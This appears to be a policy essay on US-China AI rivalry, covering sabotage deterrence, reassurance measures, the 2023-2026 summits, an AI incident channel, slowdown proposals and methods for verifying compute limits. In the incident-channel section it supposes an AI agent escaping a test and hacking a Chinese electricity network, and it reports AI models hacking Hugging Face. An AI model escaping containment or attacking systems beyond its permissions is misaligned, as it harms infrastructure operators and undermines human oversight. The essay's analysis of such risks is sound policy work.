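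A government must also believe that its rival would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American nuclear policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Suppose that China rates American domination as a loss of 60 and war as a loss of 100, and that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the American project and a 10 percent chance of starting a war. If *p* is the probability that the United States would otherwise dominate China, sabotage is worthwhile for China when 0.5 × 60 × *p* is greater than 0.1 × 100, that is, when *p* is above one third. If the risk of war is above 30 percent, sabotage is never worthwhile, even if China is certain that the United States would otherwise dominate it.

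China could hurt American AI by cutting off its supply of chips from Taiwan, without attacking American territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. They also note that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to stop a dangerous shift in power.

Some American specialists want to deter the attacks that MAIM relies on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap, and recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Most of the details would stay secret, and the public version would be deliberately vague. If this worked, China's threat of sabotage would be a weaker deterrent.

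### Seeing the line and agreeing where it is

A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI research can approach superintelligence through small improvements, none of which seems worth starting a war over. Critics call this the salami-slicing problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate vague limits. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons for not attacking it. The cases also differ because an attacker knows that switching off a city's electricity is extreme, while a company that trains a somewhat better model has no such clear sign that it has crossed a limit.

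A government also has to know what its rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns against judging progress mainly by chips and data centres, because better algorithms matter too. DeepSeek's R1 seems to have surprised American intelligence. The United States might also make the opposite error: if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, it could mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

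False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one large project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and spies recognise 90 percent of the real bids but mistake 10 percent of the harmless projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, they would report 45 real bids and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false.

Dispersed or hidden computing would be harder to monitor and sabotage. Laboratories might divide their work among many smaller sites, and each side has reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI tools to help inspectors eventually, but Arnold doubts that such tools will exist in time. Defenders of MAIM also suggest that governments could agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays visible and vulnerable.

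The hardest disagreement to settle is how quickly AI would advance from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Some forecasts put this at days or less, which would leave no time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. If those projections are right, a government would have time to act but might spend much of it arguing about whether recursive self-improvement had started.

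Inspections would help with all of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to attack but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to attack. It could threaten something else until it got inspections, but that would look like blackmail.

Nuclear history partly supports the defenders. In 1946 the United States proposed handing its atomic monopoly to an international body, and the Soviet Union refused because it suspected a plan to preserve American dominance. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the later treaty against spreading nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. But that vulnerability came from weapons that both sides could count.

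### AI that does its own research

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from research in which AI only assists people. That boundary is becoming harder to find because AI does a growing share of the laboratories' work. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of AI agents in engineering may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If AI does a quarter of a laboratory's research one year, half the next and nearly all of it the year after, the laboratory can cross the boundary without a new building or a new kind of chip. Satellite images wouldn't show the change, because the only difference would be that people make fewer of the decisions.

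Leading companies in both countries are moving toward recursion at the same time. A government that promised to sabotage any recursion might have to attack several companies, including some whose work resembled that of its own laboratories. It would probably hesitate, and its rival would know that.

On the other hand, automated research makes a sudden lead more plausible, so governments have more reason to take the danger seriously. It also needs a lot of computing power, and large data centres are still easy to find in satellite images. The threat of sabotage is therefore more believable against a huge project that runs for months in a few known places than against a gradual change in the way many laboratories work.

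MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the amount of computing power in data centres. Such limits are easier to monitor and leave more time to recover from a mistake. But they would delay useful AI, and a limit low enough to be safe might require both countries to close existing data centres.

### Convincing a rival that it is safe

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could earn some of that trust. They assume the country might get powerful AI well before anyone else, and look for ways to convince rivals that it would not then threaten their survival.

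The United States does not have to convince China's leaders completely. They may doubt that AI can bring lasting dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that an American government would use that dominance to destroy China's independence. If they thought the first claim 70 percent likely, and each later claim 70 percent likely if the earlier ones were true, *p* in the earlier example would be about 34 percent, just enough to justify sabotage. If American measures cut the last probability to 50 percent, *p* would fall to about 25 percent and sabotage would no longer be justified.

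Reassurance is difficult because a promise that binds the United States today may do little to constrain it once AI has made it far stronger and richer. The people in charge may also change, or want more once they have more power.

Private companies build most American AI, but this may not reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, which a company built, as evidence of American state power.

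An expensive gesture isn't enough either, because an aggressive American government would pay more for it than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and dominating China would be worth 50 to the aggressive government and nothing to the restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 for a gesture that prevented the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate China later. Money spent in advance therefore doesn't show China which kind of government it faces. A cost that falls only on a government that breaks its word does help, and in this example it has to be at least 50.

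| Measure | Cost to the United States | Why China might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Damage to its reputation if it breaks them | A dominant country can ignore its reputation |
| AI models with instructions to respect other countries' sovereignty | Fewer military uses | Developers can't make models obey reliably, and anyone with the model can retrain it |
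| A bigger role for Congress in decisions to attack | Less speed and secrecy | Presidents have found ways round such rules |
| Chips held by a third country, which keeps them if the United States attacks | Possible loss of the chips | They may be worth little compared with dominance |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Loss of the option to strike first | The United States might fool the sensors or keep other weapons |
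| Automatic shutdown of important systems after an American first strike | Disaster if there is a false alarm | It might build new systems without the mechanism |

Most measures the United States could adopt now are weak. Stronger rules on war powers would give a president's opponents grounds for criticism, but American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy. The wording of such rules could also leave out attacks by AI systems. A 2014 bill that never became law covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so an AI attack that ended within a day might not have counted.

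Holding chips abroad is more promising because the United States could keep using them over the internet. The host country would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But the host would have to act before American forces retook the chips, and by then powerful AI might have made the loss of even a large stock seem minor.

Weapons that could be used only for defence would offer the strongest guarantee, but they don't exist yet, and each side would want firing conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. Patell and Guest think simpler limits are more realistic, such as a missile that disables itself over a certain country. That requires only detecting the missile's location, whereas limiting a missile to self-defence requires determining who started the war.

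They admit that the US government is far from accepting the boldest of these ideas today. But the general approach has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

### What each approach would do in a crisis

A threat of sabotage could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack remove the benefit of striking first, but MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, so the benefit remains. Arnold describes a scenario in which each government fears being attacked if it looks close to superintelligence, and so attacks first. The stages of escalation are meant to prevent this, and a country can survive losing a data centre much more easily than losing a city. But that helps only if its leaders don't respond to a missile strike on their own territory with a more severe attack.

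Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects and hides its AI projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack. In the earlier example, if protection cut China's chance of success from 50 to 10 percent, sabotage would never be worthwhile. But protecting and hiding the projects would take years, and China might decide to attack before the work was finished.

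Reassurance lowers the pressure to attack, because a government that doesn't expect to be dominated can wait for better information. But it has to be in place before a crisis. A promise made during one looks like a way to gain time, since an aggressive government would make the same promise. Some measures could also cause alarm. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote new rules for AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons.

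In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends both mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience. A country that expected to survive losing the race would have less reason to launch a preventive attack.

MAIM also depends on some reassurance. A government that stops short of a recursion has to believe that its rival will then leave its data centres alone. If it expects sabotage either way, it has no reason to stop.

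## 2023 to December 2026: talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risk

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They had not agreed on any limit to AI development. American officials announced some other commitments that do not appear in Chinese accounts.

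### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 governments and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

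In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this, so there is little doubt that they agreed. They gave up little by promising it, since neither had announced a plan to let a machine make that decision, and neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise. It also doesn't cover software that detects an attack or advises a president on how to respond.

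### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, soon after Anthropic had given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing an incentive to support a protocol on AI misuse and crisis communication.

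Neither government's official account of the summit between Trump and Xi mentions AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for better use of military channels. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries.

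Both governments adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" usually means crisis stability and arms-race stability together. Xi defined it much more loosely, as mostly cooperation, with competition "within proper limits". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals and Beijing a doctrine.

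### Washington, September 2026

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The ministry apparently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

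After the summit of 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. It did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

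CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the channel to both governments, not just Washington, along with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, gives a vaguer version in the opinion article *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), which says the leaders agreed to make good use of AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse.

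Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but economic officials arranged the new dialogue. The economic officials can reach their leaders quickly and already meet often. But they also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the talks on AI. China has broken off security talks over other disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over US arms sales to Taiwan.

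### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the American rule on remote access to chips. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

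The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), instead reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. It still uses the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both leaders would say "super intelligence".

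Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the same day, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms-control talks.

| Meeting | Both governments reported | Only one reported |
|---|---|---|
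| Geneva, May 2024 | That the talks took place | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | Each side's own explanation of the phrase |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications | United States: the term "super intelligence" |
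| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A general interest in reducing AI risks | United States: human involvement in major military decisions |

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Xinhua's summary is short, and Beijing may not want to publicise a promise about its armed forces. But Beijing could easily deny any such commitment later, because it has not acknowledged one.

Even if both governments confirmed it, the understanding might change very little. American rules already require human judgment over the use of force, and neither country has said what makes an action "major". People were involved in the decision to strike Minab, and the strike still went wrong. A stricter agreement would have to specify what a person must check and how much time they need.

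### What an incident channel can do

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up the link the next year. They chose written messages to give people time to translate and think.

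The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and the United States sent aircraft to help the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

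An AI channel could help in a similar way if an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity network. Washington could explain what had happened and help stop the agent before Beijing decided it was under attack. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, as Roytburg notes.

The victim would still have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose one in four such break-ins is a deliberate attack, and governments always report their accidents. If an attacker would also claim to have had an accident half the time, the message lowers the chance that the break-in was deliberate from 25 to 14 percent. A warning that arrives before the victim notices the break-in is more convincing, because an attacker would be revealing its own operation. If only one attacker in ten would send such a warning,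 the chance falls to 3 percent. The channel is therefore most useful if governments report incidents early.

To do that, they need to know what to report. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could lead to war. Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable for AI. A government also can't report what its companies haven't told it, and a company may hesitate to admit that its model has attacked someone.

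Communication in a crisis also depends on the other government answering. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats struggled for hours to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link in 2008. Yet when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China had also cancelled several military talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, and the talks resumed only after the Woodside summit.

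Some Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver. They fear that the lines make American forces more willing to take risks near China's coast. The same objection could apply to AI if having a channel to explain accidents makes companies less careful about preventing them.

Direct contact has sometimes worked. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that no American attack was coming, because intelligence suggested that China feared one. An AI incident might be easier to discuss than one involving a ship or aircraft near Taiwan, because neither government would have to give up a territorial claim to admit that a program had malfunctioned. But the record suggests that China may stop answering when it wants to show anger, which is when an unexplained cyberattack would be most dangerous.

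### The dispute over slowing down

An incident channel helps after something goes wrong. Many people who build AI want governments to reduce the danger earlier by controlling the speed of development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

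In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's work, saying that American competition could not justify "recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the UN Security Council that month, Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system.

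In November, Amodei proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause.

Trump rejected new curbs on AI before he met Xi in September. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) presented this as a sign that Xi was open to some limits.

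Xi's statement is weak evidence that China would slow down, because keeping AI under human control is compatible with developing it as fast as possible. Beijing also benefits from looking responsible while it asks for looser chip controls. Lee thinks China is likely to write more rules for AI agents while speeding up their development, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead.

Critics of a slowdown argue that China would not reciprocate. Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The 90-day wait in his plan is almost as long as the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for China's best open-weight model. If Chinese laboratories kept up their pace while American ones paused, one wait would nearly close that gap.

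That calculation probably exaggerates the risk. American companies could still sell and improve the model during the wait, and they have stronger models they haven't released. Chinese laboratories learn partly by distilling American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. But repeated waits would add up unless China also slowed down or the rules changed as it caught up.

Neither government has publicly offered the other a specific limit, so there has been no public refusal. China rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because the United States and Russia have far more of them. It could make the same objection to a freeze on compute, which would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one. An equal cap would instead disadvantage the United States, which would have to switch off most of its chips.

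A limit on the size of any single training run might be easier to accept. It would affect American companies first, because they can afford the largest runs, but they could keep using their chips to serve customers. The limit would also give China time to catch up, so Beijing would have good reason to agree and Washington to refuse.

Some opponents suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could meet demanding safety requirements most easily. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. These concerns are good reasons to design the rules carefully, but they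 aren't evidence about whether slower development would prevent a catastrophe.

### Could either side check a limit?

If the two countries agreed to limit the training of any model to 10²⁷ operations, about 300 times what DeepSeek used for V3, a project large enough to break the limit would be hard to hide. At a realistic 40 percent of their top speed, 81,000 H100s would need about a year to reach it. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about as much computing power as those 81,000 chips.

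Hiding one would become easier as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, 9,000 chips could do the same job after two years. The governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary companies.

**Counting chips** is the most obvious way to check. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later look for it in a registered data centre. The count would miss chips already smuggled, and China would also have to open its own factories to inspectors. Estimates from outside can be badly wrong, as the American forecast of Huawei's output in 2025 was. Even a perfect count would not show how the chips were being used.

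**Inspecting data centres** could answer that question. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The company would later show inspectors a record of the training, and they could repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could check a random sample of the chips instead of all of them. If an illegal run used 1 percent of the chips at a site, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

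Inspections work only at sites that inspectors know about, and companies would fear that inspectors might steal their methods. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile bases in 1988, but neither had to reveal how to build a better missile. China has never let Americans inspect its nuclear forces, but it accepts international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

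**Power use** is easier to monitor from a distance. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site with 81,000 would draw about 113 megawatts. Satellites can detect the cooling equipment, substations and waste heat of such a site. But a cluster of 9,000 would use less than 13 megawatts and could be hidden inside a large factory. A site that serves customers may also look the same as one that trains a forbidden model. Computing power is hard to estimate even at a known location. Cottier and Bye's highest plausible figure for the site in Inner Mongolia was about four times their lowest.

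**Reporting by chips** could reduce the need for visits. A chip could keep a signed record of its work or help to prove where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, there and back, it can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer.

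Most chips now in use were not designed to keep such records, and an owner with enough time and equipment might tamper with new chips that were. Beijing has already suspected the H20 of containing hidden controls, and Washington would have similar doubts about reports from Huawei's chips, so engineers from both countries would probably have to design and test the mechanism together.

A combination would be much harder to evade than any one method, since a cheat would need unregistered chips, a hidden building and an unexplained supply of electricity. The two countries could probably detect a very large forbidden training run within months if both allowed inspections. They would have much more trouble pacing automated research, as requested in the July letter. Research agents can run on the same chips as customers' agents and split their experiments among many sites, so inspectors would need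 to know what the agents were working on, which would expose many more of a company's secrets.

### Two readings of the talks

Supporters of the talks can point out that arms control has begun this way before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, and they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. Analysts cited by CBS News say the Washington summit set up working groups that could keep disputes from growing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would help the governments describe a dangerous model in the same terms, which they would have to do before limiting one.

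The Beijing Review article argues that American restrictions and Chinese efforts at self-reliance reinforce each other, creating a technological security dilemma that dialogue can keep under control. Chinese state media have an interest in blaming American restrictions, but Jervis's theory of the security dilemma supports the general point.

The same history also supports a less hopeful reading, because the arms race continued despite the hotline and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew nearly tenfold between 1963 and 1986. Rivals can use a crisis line to make competition safer without competing less. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Sarah Kreps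 of Cornell told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief that AI is valuable for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

The less hopeful reading fits the evidence better so far. Everything both governments have confirmed concerns communication or the use of nuclear weapons, and none of it requires AI laboratories to change what they do. These steps are still worthwhile, because a false alarm could start a war even if the two countries never agree to slow down.

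Their next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026), though Beijing usually confirms Xi's trips only a few days ahead. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, so trade is likely to take up much of their time. A joint definition of an AI incident would be a modest result, but it would give officials in both capitals something specific to report and a reason to respond.
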